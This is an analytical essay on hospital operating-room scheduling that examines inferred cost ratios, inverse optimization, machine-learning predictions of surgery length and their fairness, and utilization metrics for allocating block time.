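People may also not solve newsvendor problems rationally. According to Darden's *Project on Behavioral Operations (BeOps)*, a page from the University of Virginia's business school, people, including executives and students who had studied the problem, did badly in more than 18 laboratory experiments. They stayed too close to average demand and gave too much weight to the latest result. Culverhouse's *Why We Get Inventory Wrong and How to Get It Right* describes a newer study by Cary Deck, which found that experience minimizes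 the pull toward the average, and people who book surgery have plenty of experience. In any case, that pull cannot explain the cardiac bookings, because in the example only 44% of cases would overrun if the booker always reserved the average length.

Generalizing from this hospital would be unwise because it had only four surgeons, so the habits of one could move the median. Heart surgery is also unusual in how few operations fit into a day. Two heart cases of average length at the New York health system would take 768 minutes, and the room in this study was open for 690. Surgeons who wanted to do two in a day had a reason to book less time than they needed, which a surgeon with six cataract patients would not have.

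### Why more data cannot settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a much more general version of this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They were writing about inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of AI research that tries to infer what people want from what they do. They model a person as a reward function, which scores actions and outcomes by how much the person wants them, and a planner, which turns those wants into behavior. All of the person's biases and mistakes belong to the planner. For someone who books surgery, the cost ratio is part of the reward function and a bad forecast is part of the planner.

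Their first theorem is that any reward function is compatible with any behavior, given a suitable planner. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always does what the person was seen to do. The theorem already assumes that the observer can predict the person's every action, so further observation would not help identify the reward function.

Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't rule out such a planner, absurd as it is. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together, and found that some absurd explanations are among the simplest. In one, the person wants nothing and acts by reflex. In another, she wants only to do, at each moment, whatever she was seen to do. A realistic account of human bias is probably much longer, because it has to specify how strong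 each bias is and when it operates, though they support this claim with arguments and a conjecture, not a proof. Simplicity also can't separate the realistic account from its mirror image, in which the person wants the exact opposite and plans so perversely that she behaves the same way. The program for the mirror image is hardly longer, since it only needs two minus signs.

They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how rational they are, because the observer can't learn both from behavior alone. Olivares and colleagues made such an assumption whenever they fixed the forecasts or the cost ratio to solve for the other.

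A hospital administrator can reasonably dismiss the perverse booker, since common sense rules out most of the planners in the theorem. But an optimistic surgeon and a manager who hates empty rooms are both ordinary, so we can't use common sense to tell which of them produced a booking of 110 minutes.

Other kinds of evidence can help if the hospital is willing to make some assumptions. It could ask surgeons to record how long they expect a case to take, separately from the time they want to reserve. If the surgeons answer honestly, the difference would indicate the cost ratio. The hospital could also show bookers an accurate forecast and see whether they change their bookings. If they do, the old bookings probably contained a forecasting error, but otherwise preference and understatement both remain possible.

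### Later estimates from other hospitals

*An Empirical Examination of Scheduling Decisions in Peri-operative Services* (Venkataraman, Fredendall and colleagues, 2012) uses the same method at a South Carolina teaching hospital with 27 operating rooms. It covers all types of surgery and adds the areas where patients wait before an operation and recover afterwards.

| Area | Patients | Median cost ratio | Lowest | Highest |
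|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-operative area | 894 | 1.66 | 1.12 | 7.5 |
| Operating rooms | 1,045 | 0.41 | 0.001 | 141 |
| Recovery | 498 | 0.87 | 0.23 | 175 |

In the operating rooms, then, one minute of overrun seemed to count as much as about two and a half idle minutes. Venkataraman and colleagues present this as agreeing with the cardiac study, but that study's medians were above 1, meaning its hospital gave idle time more weight than overruns. The difference may have more to do with the hospitals' circumstances than with their values. The South Carolina hospital had booked only 38% of its available OR hours, and when most of the time is unbooked, a generous booking rarely keeps another patient out.

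The range of the ratios is a bigger problem. A ratio of 141 means the case had less than a 1% chance of finishing in its booked time, and a ratio of 0.001 means it was almost certain to. It is hard to believe that any manager's priorities vary that much from one patient to the next. The researchers forecast the length of each case from the type of surgery, the number of procedures, the surgeon's experience and the severity of the case, which together explained 38% of the variation in length. A surgeon who knows that a particular patient needs only a small repair will book much less time than such a forecast suggests, and the method treats her knowledge as a preference. The mean ratio in the operating rooms was 1.4, but the median was below 1, so even the direction of the hospital's preference depends on which average one uses. The researchers did not formally test whether any of the ratios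 differed from 1.

They also found higher ratios for severe cases and for cases with several procedures, and concluded that the hospital tried harder to avoid idle time in those. A simpler explanation is that bookers didn't add enough minutes for the extra difficulty.

The pre-operative result has a different cause. The researchers had expected a ratio below 1, because a delay there can hold up an expensive operating room. But nurses could not record a patient as ready until the surgeon or anesthesiologist had visited, and these visits were often late, as were some laboratory reports. These delays made the recorded stays longer than planned, so the formula produced a ratio that misleadingly suggested the hospital disliked having idle nurses. The researchers knew this only because they had followed staff for two to eight hours at a time. Their observations also support the recovery result.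 Recovery staff were proud that they had not held up an operating room in five years, and they borrowed nurses from the pre-operative area to keep it that way.

The researchers also noticed managers sending staff home early on quiet days, sometimes when the hospital later paid overtime. Apparently, the people who reserved the time preferred idle minutes to overruns and the people responsible for the daily budget preferred the opposite, so a single cost ratio for the whole hospital averages two conflicting preferences.

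Rath and Rajaram (2022), in *Staff Planning for Hospitals with Implicit Cost Estimation and Stochastic Optimization*, went further by using the inferred costs to plan staffing. They studied how the Ronald Reagan UCLA Medical Center decided how many anesthesiologists to put on regular duty and how many to keep on call. Some costs were known. The hospital paid an extra $1,000 to each on-call anesthesiologist it used and $180 for an hour of overtime, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *A Scheduling Tool that Considers Employee Preferences*. Nobody had set a price on an anesthesiologist's idle hour or on the annoyance of spending a day on call without being called in, so the researchers inferred both from past decisions.

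An earlier version of the study, *Staff Planning for Hospitals with Cost Estimation and Optimization* (2019), put the cost of idle time at 94% more than that of overtime, which would be about $350 an hour. It put the cost of an unused day on call at 56% more than that of a used one, or about $1,560. The on-call figure would be high if a planner kept the list short out of respect for her colleagues' free time, or if she underestimated how much surgery was coming.

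Rath and Rajaram then gave these costs to an optimizer, whose plans cost about 16% less than the hospital's own. UCLA Anderson Review puts the saving at $2.17 million a year, but that combines explicit and implicit costs, so part of it is inferred and would never appear in the hospital's accounts. Inferring costs from past decisions also requires the planner to have decided well, yet a 16% saving means that she could have done much better. Both can be true if she knew what mattered but couldn't calculate the best plan, which again assumes that we can tell her preferences from her mistakes.

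### Recovering a whole objective function

Inverse optimization extends the newsvendor rule from one unknown weight to many. It takes past schedules and finds the objective function that makes them the best possible, or nearly so, whereas an ordinary optimizer starts with the objective function and finds the best schedule. Researchers have used inverse optimization to study route choices, electricity use and the goals of medical treatment, according to the review *Inverse Optimization* (2021).

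An informative recent example comes from a chemical plant. In *Uncovering expert objectives in production planning via inverse optimization*, Dixit, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied 70 production plans that Dow Chemical Company staff had drawn up for a plant with eight products. After interviewing a planner, they listed seven things the planners might care about, such as the cost of holding stock, running short of a product, and gaps in production. For any set of weights on these seven things, they could calculate how much worse each real plan scored than the best possible plan. They used 50 plans to find the weights that made the total difference smallest, and the other 20 to test those weights.

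The study stands out because the researchers took their interpretations back to an expert planner, who confirmed five of the first seven. For example, the method had given the cost of holding stock a weight of zero, although it was the only item on the list with a known price, and the planner said that nobody ever calculated it. The planner rejected the other two. The researchers had inferred from the weights that planners balanced gaps in production against stock levels, but planners almost never left a gap on purpose. The old plans contained a few short gaps that nobody could explain, and since the method had to make those plans look nearly optimal, it could not penalize gaps heavily.

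Hospital schedules are full of gaps. A room may stand empty because a patient had a fever that morning or a surgeon was at a funeral. If the record shows only an empty hour, a method that infers priorities from past bookings will count it as evidence that the hospital doesn't mind empty hours.

Weights may also change with the situation. *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models* (2026) includes a test in which the method learns how a planner's goals in assigning workers to shifts vary with conditions such as demand. That would suit a hospital that tolerates overtime in flu season but not in July. However, the planner was synthetic, so the researchers knew its true preferences in advance, which nobody can know for a real planner.

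### Software that copies past schedules

Inverse optimization at least produces weights that an expert can examine and reject. Software can also learn to schedule by imitating past schedules, without inferring the goals behind them.

*Human-Machine Collaborative Optimization via Apprenticeship Scheduling* (Gombolay, Jensen and colleagues, 2018) presents a system of this kind. Whenever an expert assigned a task, the software compared it with the tasks the expert could have assigned at that moment but didn't, and it learned to rank the options from many such pairs. After 15 demonstrations on artificial problems, it chose the right action up to 95% of the time. It still learned well when the demonstrator chose wrongly in as many as 20% of cases. The team also trained a version to help nurses at a Boston hospital manage rooms, staff and equipment, and the nurses and doctors in the study accepted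 90% of its high-quality recommendations.

These are good results, and imitation may be the most practical way to capture knowledge that experts find hard to put into words. But coping with occasional slips is different from coping with a shared habit. If all the bookers at a hospital reserve too little time, the software has no examples of long enough bookings to learn from. Staff approval is a weak safeguard here, since people who are used to short bookings will probably find them reasonable.

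If the hospital in the example trains software on its past bookings of 110 minutes, the software learns to book 110 minutes and matches the staff perfectly, but 61% of the cases overrun. Suppose the staff thought an overrun minute was as bad as 1.75 idle minutes, but had been underestimating case lengths by 17%. With an accurate forecast, they would have wanted 133 minutes.

Training the software on actual lengths corrects the forecast, but the hospital still has to supply a cost ratio. If the hospital uses the 1.6 ratio implied by its old bookings, the software will again book 110 minutes. The old mistake will remain despite the better forecast, and it will now look like a policy.

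Liu and colleagues chose the points and penalties in their simulation themselves, which avoided copying anyone's habits. Their numbers may be wrong for a given hospital, but its staff can at least read and debate them.

The University of Pittsburgh Medical Center also made a priority explicit. UCLA Anderson Review's *A Major Medical Center Gets a Cheaper, Fairer Way to Assign Doctors* reports that new software for assigning anesthesiologists across the center's 11 hospitals saves an estimated $800,000 a year. The center could have cut costs by a further 8.6% by dropping a rule that doctors take turns being on call. It kept the rule because, without it, doctors who had agreed to work at several hospitals would have been on call more than their colleagues. An algorithm given only the finished rosters might have classified the extra cost as poor planning.

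## How predicted surgery lengths favour some outcomes over others

Whoever builds a model to predict surgery lengths decides what information to use and which kinds of error to avoid. Those decisions affect who works late and whose surgery fits into the day, so the forecast involves value choices even though it can be checked against the surgery's actual length.

### What goes into a prediction

Developers usually predict a surgery's length from the planned procedure and details about the surgeon, the patient and the setting. In *Predicting Surgery Duration with Neural Heteroscedastic Regression*, Ng, Gabriel and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks on records from a large US health system. The procedure mattered most, but the surgeon, the patient's sex, the type of anesthesia and the location also improved the predictions. The patient's other illnesses, such as diabetes, made little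 difference. The researchers had to discard about a fifth of the records because they listed implausible durations of less than five minutes or more than 24 hours.

The surgeon can matter even more within one specialty. In *Comparison of Machine Learning Algorithms for Predicting Spine Surgery Duration*, the surgeon's identity was the most influential input.

Newer models also use free text. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Pediatric Urological Surgery Duration Through Multimodal Patient-Physician Feature Fusion*, studied 4,526 operations at a children's hospital in China. Surgeons there described the same operation in many ways, so the researchers used a language model to sort the plans into 23 categories and extract details of each child's anatomy from the notes. The predictions were off by an average of 11.4 minutes. That error is very small for this field, but it is still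 almost 30% of the average operation's length of 38.6 minutes.

*Accuracy of operative time prediction in endometriosis surgery*, a randomized pilot study, found that estimates of surgery length based on the most preoperative information were accurate less often than those based on a single piece of information. The gap was 19 to 23 percentage points, but the trial was so small that this could be due to chance.

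Some inputs also limit what a hospital can do with the prediction. *Development of Predictive Model of Surgical Case Durations Using Machine Learning Approach* (Park, Roh and colleagues, 2025) used records from Seoul National University Hospital, and its model's most influential input was whether the case had the 8 a.m. slot. Staff who are still choosing a slot don't have that information. *Generalisable prediction model of surgical case duration* (Kabata, Ito and colleagues, 2025) left out the surgeon's identity so that other hospitals could use its model, but it kept the booked time, which may still include the surgeon's own estimate.

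### Which errors the model learns to avoid

Training adjusts a model to minimise its loss function, the formula that scores its predictions on past cases. Different loss functions lead to different bookings for the same patient. For example, a patient's five closest matches in the records might have had surgeries lasting 90, 100, 110, 130 and 170 minutes. The table shows the scores for three possible predictions for her, where lower is better.

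| Prediction | Squared error | Absolute error | Cost if an overrun minute counts as 1.75 idle minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 min | 4,500 | **110** | 170 |
| 120 min | **4,000** | 120 | 165 |
| 130 min | 4,500 | 130 | **160** |

The mean, 120 minutes, minimizes squared error, which penalizes one large miss more than several small ones. The median, 110 minutes, minimizes absolute error, which counts every minute of error equally. The last column shows the 64th percentile, which the newsvendor rule gives for that cost ratio. All three predictions use the same five cases, and each is the most accurate by its own measure.

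Many developers train on the logarithm of the length, which penalizes errors relative to the length of the case. For this patient, squared error on the log scale gives a prediction of 117 minutes. Kabata and colleagues trained their model this way on data from two Japanese hospitals and tested it on 17,559 later cases. They describe its systematic bias as negligible, but by their calibration figures, a case predicted to take 30 minutes typically took about 35, so a room with ten such cases in a day would finish about 50 minutes late.

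The error measure can also determine which model looks best. In the study by Ng and colleagues, one model had the lowest absolute error, 23.1 minutes, but another had the lowest squared error. Rosenthal and colleagues chose squared error for their Philadelphia model because they wanted fewer large misses. Their model underestimated 9.7% of cases by more than an hour, compared with 13.8% for the averages in the records system. It still tended to underestimate the longest cases.

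Duke University's health system changed the loss function to suit its priorities. The first model described in *Development, deployment, and implementation of a machine learning surgical case length prediction* (Zaribafzadeh, Webster and colleagues, 2023) overestimated the length of short cases far more often than it underestimated it. The researchers worried that this would reduce the number of cases and the hospital's revenue, and the health system required overestimates and underestimates to balance. They therefore adjusted the penalties by up to 10% in either direction, separately for cases of up to 30 minutes and for longer ones, and searched for values that kept both the total error and the imbalance small.

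| Prediction compared with actual length | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| More than 20% too long | 24.6% | 20.7% |
| Within 20% | 57.8% | 58.7% |
| More than 20% too short | 17.6% | 20.6% |

Accuracy improved slightly, but the main effect was to produce fewer predictions that were much too long and more that were much too short. The number that were much too short rose by about 820 in the test set of 27,303 cases. Balancing the two kinds of error treats them as equally bad, which would not suit a hospital that minds overruns more than idle time.

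The Duke model still predicted surgery lengths clearly better than the hospital's booking staff did. In 33,815 cases from August to December 2022, the share of predictions that were much too short was 11.2 percentage points lower for the model than for the staff, while the share that were much too long was 5.3 points higher.

### Correcting estimates that are too short

People often err in one direction when they estimate surgery lengths. In *CPT to RVU conversion improves model performance*, booking staff predicted far too little time for 49.3% of cases and far too much for 6.6%. The study's model predicted far too little time for 16.1% of cases and far too much for about 19%.

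Kwong, Noorchenarboo and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing surgical efficiency*, found the same tendency in 17,246 general surgery operations at three Canadian hospitals. The surgeons' estimates averaged 18.5 minutes too short, while the average of a neural network's predictions was within half a minute of the actual average. The network improved much less on individual cases. According to a summary of the study, *Can AI Predict How Long a Surgery Will Take*, the typical error fell only from 35.3 minutes to 31.8, and the surgeons' estimates explained as much of the variation in length as the network's predictions did. The surgeons seem to have known which cases would take longer but asked for too little time. Adding 18 minutes to every estimate would have removed nearly all of the average shortfall without machine learning.

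Correcting this bias by booking an extra 18.5 minutes for each case adds 74 minutes to the day in a room with four cases, so a list that only just fit will either have to drop a patient or have a planned finish more than an hour late. The summary's prediction that hospitals will complete more procedures per day seems doubtful if the main change is longer bookings. But some of the patients dropped from the list would have been sent home on the day anyway, after fasting and traveling to the hospital.

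The best evidence on what happens in practice is still a randomized trial from 2018. *Effect of a predictive model on planned surgical duration accuracy* (Strömblad, Baxter-King and colleagues, 2021) reports the results for 683 patients who had colorectal or gynecological surgery at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer center in New York. The day before surgery, the researchers randomly assigned each case to either a machine learning prediction or the usual estimate.

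| Average per case | Usual estimate | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicted length | 59.3 min | 49.5 min |
| Next patient's wait past the planned start | 49.4 min | 16.3 min |
| Time from the end of a case to the start of the next | 70.6 min | 69.1 min |
| Patient's time in the facility before surgery | 173.3 min | 148.1 min |

The wait fell by 33 minutes although the error fell by only ten, probably because the model made fewer predictions that were too short. Physician's Weekly's *Machine Learning Tool May Streamline OR Scheduling* quotes the researchers as saying they had minimized the skew toward underprediction. If the hospital expects the first case to take longer, it can ask the second patient to come in later, and she spends the time at home. Surgeons did not have longer gaps between cases as a result.

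This is impressive for a change that replaced only one number. But the trial covered two specialties at one hospital. Because the predictions arrived the day before surgery, when the list of patients was probably already settled, the trial can't show whether more realistic predictions would have kept some patients off the list. Rosenthal and colleagues' model is now in use in Philadelphia, and they plan a separate study of its effect on waits and the number of cases.

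### Less overtime, more unused time

Lex, Abbas and colleagues (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Predict-Then-Optimize Elective Orthopedic Surgery Scheduling*, looked at the earlier step of choosing which patients get surgery in a given week. They trained models on about 500,000 knee and hip replacements and gave the predictions to an optimizer, which filled five rooms for 11 surgeons. It counted a minute of overtime as twice as bad as an unused minute. The researchers then replayed each schedule with the actual lengths, for 104 simulated weeks. These are the weekly averages with a waiting list of 1,000 patients and time slots of 15 minutes:

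| Lengths the optimizer used | Overtime | Unused time | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average for the operation | 1,562 min | 141 min | 125.0 |
| Machine learning prediction | 1,041 min | 261 min | 124.8 |
| Actual length, known in advance | 0 min | 0 min | 119.0 |

Across the settings tested, the predictions reduced overtime by roughly 300 to 500 minutes a week and left 70 to 192 more minutes unused. Nurses and anesthesiologists gain most, because each room closes 12 to 20 minutes earlier on average. The hospital saves on overtime but pays for more empty time. Based on the figures in the table, this trade is worthwhile unless the hospital considers an idle minute more than four times as bad as an overtime minute, so most hospitals should probably accept it.

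Patients gain little from the predictions. With the 1,000-patient list, the number of cases hardly changed. With a list of only 250 patients and the same 15-minute slots, the predictions led to 121.6 cases a week instead of 124.9, or about 170 fewer a year. Lex and colleagues do not consider such differences clinically meaningful. More surprisingly, the bottom row of the table shows that an optimizer that knew every length in advance eliminated overtime and unused time but treated six fewer patients a week than the old method, and it treated fewer in seven of the eight settings. Part of the overtime under the old method came from treating those extra patients. A manager who wants shorter waiting lists might reasonably accept that overtime.

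The simulation had no limits on recovery beds or staff. It may also overstate the advantage over current practice, because many hospitals use each surgeon's own average, which could not be tested because the data did not identify surgeons. When the optimizer was allowed to move surgeons between rooms during the day, overtime rose to 1,435 minutes, because a wrong prediction in one room delayed the surgeon's next case in another.

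Researchers can also choose to predict something other than the length of a case. UMass Amherst's *Scheduling Surgeons* describes a study that used nearly 86,500 surgeries at Baystate Medical Center in Massachusetts to predict how long a surgeon is free between operations. These gaps were longer before and after emergencies, before heart surgery and around highly demanding operations, and shorter in eye surgery and orthopedics. Muge Capan, one of the researchers, hopes hospitals can use the longer gaps for other work.

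A schedule with no gaps for the surgeon would help a hospital short of surgeons, but it may need a second room and team standing ready, and it may keep patients waiting. A gap after a long emergency may also give the surgeon needed rest. Capan recognizes this and warns that surgeons are "not machines" and should not be overused.

### Who can lose from an accurate prediction

A patient can lose her place on the schedule because a model predicts the length of her surgery more accurately. When only overtime and idle time counted, the fourth patient in the earlier example, who needed 90 minutes, got her surgery as long as a minute of overtime weighed less than two idle minutes. If a better model correctly predicts 105 minutes for her, including her causes an average of 55 minutes of overtime instead of 40, while leaving her out still means 80 idle minutes. She now gets her surgery only if a minute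 of overtime weighs less than 80/55, or about 1.45, idle minutes. Dexter and colleagues use a weight of 1.5, so she would not get her surgery that day. A cruder model that used the average for her operation would have included her, and the staff would have gone home later.

High body weight is one likely reason for a longer predicted surgery. Bellini and colleagues describe a study of 10,021 knee replacements in which a body mass index (BMI) over 40 was among the strongest predictors of operating time, and a study of spine surgery in which BMI was among the most influential inputs. In Lex and colleagues' simulation, most patients on the list had equal priority, and the optimizer selected those whose surgeries best filled the available operating room time. If a hospital scheduled this way every week and ignored how long patients had already waited, it could repeatedly pass over a patient whose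 predicted surgery length fit poorly into the schedule.

The longer prediction harms her only when the hospital uses it to choose between patients. If she gets a place, it gives her team enough time and makes the next patient less likely to wait. The hospital could avoid the harm by choosing patients on need and time waited, then using the predictions to set start times.

Surgeons face a similar problem. In one of Ng and colleagues' models, one surgeon was unusually fast and another unusually slow, even after accounting for the procedure. The slow surgeon may have been teaching or treating harder patients under the same procedure code. If a model predicts that surgeon's times accurately, fewer cases will fit into the same block. Kabata and colleagues left the surgeon out of their model, along with data on whether some surgeons had a teaching role. This approach gives a slow surgeon the same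 time as everyone else, so as many cases fit in the schedule, but staff and later patients bear the delay.

Teaching also makes surgery lengths harder to predict. In Seoul, Park and colleagues found that large errors were most common in the first week of the month, when new residents (doctors training in a specialty) join the teams. They excluded 40,736 cases by surgeons who operated too seldom, so their accuracy figures describe only the busier surgeons. Rosenthal and colleagues included a surgeon's identity only if the training data had more than 100 of that surgeon's cases. In one version of their model, Zhao and colleagues replaced the surgeon's name with years of practice and number of operations per year. This version can make predictions for a newcomer, but it doesn't account for how fast that particular surgeon works.

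The lengths of rare operations are hard for any model to predict. According to a study reported by Periop Leader (2026), a trade publication, hospitals should expect 44% of their cases to have little or no history for their exact combination of procedures. In Philadelphia, the machine learning model came within 30 minutes of the actual length for 59% of cases with a usable history but only 35% of those without one. It underestimated 23% of the cases without a usable history by more than an hour, compared with 10% of the others. Surgeons who take unusual cases will therefore have more days that run late, even if they work as fast as their colleagues.

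A model can estimate how uncertain each case is. Ng and colleagues trained theirs to predict a spread as well as a length, and found that this gave a better trade-off whenever idle and overrun minutes had different costs. But how a hospital uses the spread depends on its priorities. The earlier 120-minute case had a spread of 0.3 on the log scale, and a more complex case might have the same median but a spread of 0.6. A hospital that books the 64th percentile gives the ordinary case 133 minutes and the complex one 148. One that books the 38th percentile gives them 110 and 101, so the surgeon with the more uncertain case gets less time.

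### Errors by patient group

No published study seems to have examined whether models that predict surgery length make larger errors for patients of a particular race, language, sex or body weight. Developers do use such information as inputs. Rosenthal and colleagues' inputs include race, sex, BMI, insurance and whether the patient speaks English. Kabata and colleagues use sex, age and BMI but not race.

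Rosenthal and colleagues also ran their model without race and found no statistically significant difference in the results. But they compared accuracy across all patients, and a large error for a small group barely changes that average. For example, about 3.7% of the patients in their test set did not speak English. If the average error for those patients were 20 minutes larger than for everyone else, the overall average would rise by less than a minute.

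Studies of other surgical predictions give some reason for concern. In *"Fairness" Analysis of Machine Learning Models Predicting Readmission*, Shimizu, Raza and colleagues (2026) used the same surgical registry as Lex and colleagues to predict which knee replacement patients would return to the hospital or stay longer than usual. For readmission, the false alarm rate was about half as high for women as for men, and about half as high for Hispanic patients as for others. The researchers concluded that the models missed more at-risk patients in these groups. Their corrections helped, but improving one measure of fairness often worsened another.

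Other results are more reassuring. *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models*, a review, describes a study of 112,077 patients with colorectal cancer. The study's models met a common fairness test for Black patients compared with white patients and failed it only for a small, mixed category of "Other" races.

Removing race from a model doesn't necessarily make it fairer. In *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, models without race and ethnicity still missed more recurrences among minority patients, and adding the two variables reduced the gap. The same might be true of models that predict surgery lengths, but it can't be assumed, because their errors affect patients differently. A missed recurrence harms the patient whose risk the model got wrong. When a model predicts too little time for a surgery, much of the harm falls on the next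 patient in the room, who may belong to a different group. A prediction that is too long can make the patient lose her own place on the list. A fairness test for surgery lengths would therefore have to report both the size and direction of the errors for each group.

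## How operating time is divided among surgeons and specialties

Even when a hospital predicts surgery lengths well, some patients can wait longer than others, because many can only have surgery during block time, the hours reserved for their own surgeon or specialty. Hospitals that assign block time often judge its holders by utilization, the share of that time they use. A surgeon with low utilization may lose hours to a busier colleague, so how the hospital defines use can affect who gets operating time.

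### One month under four formulas

The most common formula, according to LeanTaaS's *The data proves it*, is

utilization = (case minutes inside the block + turnover minutes) / (allocated minutes − released minutes)

LeanTaaS sells scheduling software. The article's author had worked with this formula as a manager at UCHealth, a hospital group in Colorado. A hospital can also leave out turnover time, count released time against the surgeon, or credit after-hours work.

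Suppose a surgeon has an eight-hour block every week, or 1,920 minutes over four weeks. She releases one block to attend a conference, which leaves 1,440 minutes. On one of the three remaining days, she operates until two hours past the end of her block. On each of the other two, she finishes after 315 minutes. Each day has three cases and two half-hour turnovers. Her block hours therefore include 930 minutes of cases and 180 minutes of turnover.

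| Formula | Calculation | Utilization |
|---|---|---|
| Common formula | (930 + 180) / 1,440 | 77% |
| Turnover left out | 930 / 1,440 | 65% |
| Released block counted against her | (930 + 180) / 1,920 | 58% |
| After-hours work included | (930 + 180 + 120) / 1,440 | 85% |

If the hospital requires 75%, she passes under the common formula but fails if the hospital leaves out turnover. There are reasons for each version. Surgeons don't clean the room, so it seems harsh to count turnover as wasted time. Subtracting released time encourages surgeons to give up hours they can't use, though the hospital still pays for a room that nobody else books. She did treat the patients after hours, which is a reason to credit that work, but the credit also rewards her for keeping the staff late.

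The formula used to calculate utilization can change the result for a whole specialty. Gupta, Lombardi and colleagues, in *Specialty acuity should be a consideration while assessing operating room block time*, studied 9,295 surgeries at a university hospital. Its five vascular surgeons had a utilization of 65%, one of the lowest figures in the department. But they booked 372 cases within 48 hours of surgery, more than any other group, and hospitals often release unused blocks 72 hours ahead. When Gupta and colleagues adjusted the formula for urgent cases, vascular surgery's utilization rose to 115.7%, and they concluded that block time should reflect this urgent work. The adjusted figure shows that the vascular surgeons were not idle, but a room kept open for urgent cases might serve their patients as well as a larger block.

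### Thresholds and bad luck

A hospital with a utilization threshold might review each surgeon's use of block time every three months, take a block from those who fall below the threshold, and offer it to those well above it. In 2016, surgeons in one UCHealth building with 25 ORs used 71% of their block time, so the average block would have fallen below a 75% threshold. More than half of the unused time had never been booked. Cancellations in the final week accounted for another 21% of the unused time, and cases that took less time than booked accounted for 11%.

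LeanTaaS argues that a manager can do little with a utilization figure of 54%, because the unused time may be scattered in pieces too short for another case. It suggests looking for surgeons who regularly release their blocks or finish early enough for another case. LeanTaaS profits from this advice because its software helps hospitals reallocate that time, but its reasoning is sound.

A surgeon's low utilization may also be due to chance. In a 2003 computer simulation, Dexter and colleagues gave each surgeon one eight-hour block a week. Patients requested surgery at random times and got the first block with enough room, or went elsewhere if they would have to wait more than four weeks. Case lengths followed those at the University of Iowa and averaged 3.8 hours. The researchers simulated 10,000 three-month periods and 10,000 one-year periods at each level of demand, and checked how well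 utilization in a single period reflected the surgeon's long-run average.

Measured utilization was a poor estimate of a surgeon's true average. If a surgeon's utilization over three months was 65%, the 95% confidence interval for the true average ran from 38% to 83%. After a full year it still ran from 50% to 78%, which includes the 75% threshold. The interval was wider when measured utilization was lower, so the measure was least reliable for the surgeons most likely to lose operating time.

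Utilization figures are imprecise mainly because each surgeon performs few cases. At 65% utilization, the simulated surgeon performs about 16 in three months. When patients arrive at random, that number commonly varies by four in either direction, which is a quarter of her work. Giving every case the same length did not make the figures more precise. They became more precise only when the researchers shortened the cases to 25 minutes, so that each surgeon did many more. Real figures are probably even less reliable, because the simulated surgeons never took a vacation or fell ill, and no patient cancelled.

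Suppose a committee has to take operating time from one of two surgeons, whose measured utilization over three months was 65% and 80%. In the simulation, there is at least a 16% chance that the surgeon at 65% does not have the lower true average. A manager could accept being right about five times in six, since the hours have to go to someone. A surgeon who lost time because of an unlucky three months may have to rearrange her clinics and send patients elsewhere, so she would probably want more certainty.

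Utilization works better for a specialty with many cases, where chance variation averages out, than for individual surgeons, and for many of them it works badly. Dexter, Epstein and Fahy (2023), in *Association of surgeons’ gender with elective surgical lists*, studied 8,875 surgeons in Florida and found that 46% of their operating lists (one surgeon's cases at one facility on one day) had only one case. They write that managers typically reserve too much time for surgeons with busy days and too little, in total, for surgeons with few cases, even though the latter account for most of the yearly growth in surgery. A shared pool avoids the need to measure each surgeon's utilization, because the hospital only has to forecast the group's total, but surgeons who book from it give up the fixed day that a block provides.

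### England's capped measure

England's National Health Service (NHS) set hospitals a target of 85% "touchtime" utilization by 2024/25, according to *The Importance of Surgical Cutting Time as a Key Performance Indicator* (Kirk, Barter and colleagues, 2024). Touchtime runs from the start of anesthesia until the patient leaves the OR. Gaps between cases don't count, and neither does work after the planned finish, because the measure is capped. The surgeon in the example would score about 65%.

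The argument for the cap is that teams should do their work in the hours planned for it. Without a cap, a hospital could reach the target by keeping staff late. Under an older measure without one, NHS hospital organizations ranged from 41% to 103%, according to *Is theatre utilization a valid performance indicator for NHS operating theatres?*

Zhang and Pandit (2023), in *Getting operating theatre metrics right to underpin quality improvement*, reply that the NHS could report late finishes separately. They also criticize how its national database uses the capped figure. To estimate how many more patients a hospital could treat, the database adds up a specialty's unused minutes and divides them by the length of an average case. For example, 1,200 unused minutes and an average case of 60 minutes give 20 extra patients. But five spare minutes on each of 100 lists add up to 500 minutes, even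 though no list has time for another case. The cap makes this worse because it excludes work done after hours, so a team that has already treated an extra patient then still seems to have room for another.

Long operations also tend to score poorly on this measure. Suppose a room is open for 510 minutes, as in the two London hospitals that Kirk and colleagues studied. Two 200-minute cases give a utilization of 78%, and a third would not fit. A team that starts and finishes an hour late loses 12 percentage points, even if it does all its planned work. Zhang, Dunstan and Pandit (2024), in *A tutorial on ‘capped utilisation’ as a metric and key performance target*, tested hypothetical lists and found that weekly scores would fluctuate widely and fall below 85% more often than above it, especially at specialist centers that do long, complex surgery. They found the same pattern in three years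 of NHS data, along with many implausible values, which they attribute to the algorithm rather than to data entry.

The target still applies to at least some hospitals despite these criticisms. Parallel Parliament's *Surgery* reproduces a government answer that lists 85% theatre utilization among the standards for surgical hubs, which concentrate on simple, common operations. The measure suits these hubs best because short cases leave smaller gaps at the end of the day.

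### The case for utilization

Hospitals have good reasons to keep measuring utilization. They already record when patients enter and leave the OR, so calculating it takes little extra work. Surgeons can check the calculation, and the same formula applies to the head of the department and to a new recruit. Without such a rule, operating time may go to whoever has been there longest or complains most effectively.

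Utilization also tracks real work to some extent. In London, Kirk and colleagues compared touchtime with the minutes surgeons spent operating, across 400 lists at two hospitals, and found a correlation above 0.8 at each. However, operating took up less than two-thirds of touchtime on average, and utilization also rises when a patient stays in the OR for an hour because no recovery bed is free.

NHS England's *Theatres, surgery and perioperative care*, a guide for hospitals, recommends reading capped utilization alongside other measures, such as cancellations, and acknowledges that the OR team can't control everything that affects it. This advice is sensible, but it weakens the claim that allocation by utilization is transparent, because a surgeon can't work out in advance whether she will keep her block if a committee weighs several measures.

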